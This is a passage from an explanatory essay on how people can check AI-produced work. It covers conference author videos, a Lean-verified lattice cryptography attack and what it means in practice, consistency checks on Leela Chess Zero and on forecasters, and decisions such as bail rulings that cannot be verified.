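Authors must also record a 20- to 30-minute video that explains the main ideas. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper because of a poor talk, without considering the paper's technical merits. This rule makes sense for a conference, which exists partly so that researchers can learn from one another, but it may lead reviewers to reject an important and correct theorem because its author explains it badly.

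The video is also an imperfect test of understanding, because an author could read out an explanation that an AI had written, and reviewers can't ask questions during a recording. Reviewers may be good at spotting a recited explanation, since they are experts and are told to ignore production quality, but a live conversation would be harder to pass. The video provides evidence only about the author, so the proof still has to be checked.

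### What a proved attack means for real encryption

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published results about lattice cryptography, which builds codes from problems about grids of points in many dimensions. Governments and companies are adopting these codes because quantum computers could eventually break RSA. The main result is a new quantum attack on some of the problems behind two American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Claude found the attack, and the proof checker Lean checked it.

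The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of specialists, spent two weeks studying the results. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports that the attack currently needs far more computation against the new standards than the best earlier attacks, which were already impractical. Someone who knew only that the proof was correct might have concluded that the standards were broken.

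The reason is that the theorem describes how the cost of the attack grows, and not how high it is for a particular code. The codes consist of k structured parts, each of size n. When k is fixed, the cost grows roughly as

$$n^{C \log_2 n}$$

where C is a constant that depends on k. The standards use n = 256, whose base-2 logarithm is 8, so the cost is 256^(8C), or 2^(64C). If C were 1, the attack would take 2⁶⁴ steps, which might be within reach of a large enough machine. If C were 16, it would take 2¹⁰²⁴, which no machine could ever carry out. The growth rate is the same in both cases. CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards.

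The standards also increase security by raising k while keeping n at 256, whereas the attack's advantage over older methods appears as n grows. A reader would have to know how the standards work to see why this matters. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), a guide for people who build such systems, likewise explains that the attack doesn't break lattice cryptography.

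CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, and recommends that users choose the highest security level they can and combine codes that rely on different mathematics. Lean can't check this advice because it involves a prediction about future research. The panel's specialists also relied partly on AI to judge what the AI's result meant, using models to optimize the attack and estimate the computing resources it would need.

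### Finding errors without knowing the answer

Fluri and colleagues propose looking for answers that can't all be true, which can reveal some of a system's mistakes even when nobody knows the right answers. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it puts the chance of getting through at 40%, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, and a judge can see this without knowing anything about soccer.

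Researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, a program much stronger than any person. It rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). They compared its ratings of pairs of positions that should be equally good, such as a board and its mirror image.

| Positions compared | Number tested | Ratings more than 0.1 apart | Ratings more than 0.5 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| A board without pawns, and the same board rotated or mirrored | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
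| Before and after the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Before and after the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| A position, and the same position with the colors swapped | 400,000 | 0.07% | Less than 0.01% |

A beginner can see that something is wrong when the evaluations of two mirror-image positions differ by 0.5, a quarter of the whole scale. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, Leela's estimate fell to 0% because the move let White force checkmate.

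Large contradictions were rare. When the program examined eight times as many positions before giving a rating, the number of failures fell by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. But when the researchers searched for boards that would confuse it, they found up to nine times as many failures as with random boards. The failure rate therefore depends on how hard the tester searches for failures and is a poor measure of how well the program plays.

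Passing the checks proves even less, because a useless program or forecaster could pass them. A program that rated every position 0 would pass all four, and a forecaster who gave every event a 50% chance would pass the World Cup test.

Like averaging, consistency checks help with random errors but not with errors the model repeats. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question wrongly 10% of the time, and a judge asks the question in two equivalent ways. If the errors are independent, the two answers will contradict each other 18% of the time and both be wrong 1% of the time. If the model always repeats its mistakes, the answers will never contradict each other, and both will be wrong 10% of the time.

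The contract rater could check analysis A this way by asking the AI separately what clause 22 does. If the answer is that the clause suspends clause 14 for two years, it contradicts the advice in A that the customer can leave in the first year.

### Work that has no such check

Some decisions prevent anyone from learning whether they were right. In an example from Fluri and colleagues, a judge keeps a suspect in jail because a model predicts another crime, so nobody can observe whether the suspect would have committed one. They found that GPT-3.5 was sometimes more likely to grant bail when they added crimes to the suspect's record. That is clearly a mistake, but passing such a consistency check would not prove that a model's bail decisions are right.

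Other tasks produce results that people can see, but too few to show who performs better. Suppose one adviser's business strategies succeed 60% of the time and another's 50%. A researcher would need the results of about 385 decisions from each adviser to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. A chess program can play that many games in an afternoon, but a company may make only a few such decisions in a decade.

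A computer also can't check legal advice, teaching, policy analysis or most writing against a formal statement, because nobody can write down in Lean what makes an essay good or a contract analysis complete. When professionals grade such work in tests, the results still depend on their opinions.

Secrecy can also prevent experts from checking an AI's work. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that unreleased models at the two companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government but haven't published the details, so other cryptographers can't assess them. If a weakness allowed a practical attack, the companies could prove it without revealing the method by decrypting a message that outsiders had encrypted. But they say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat, which may mean no such demonstration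 is possible yet.
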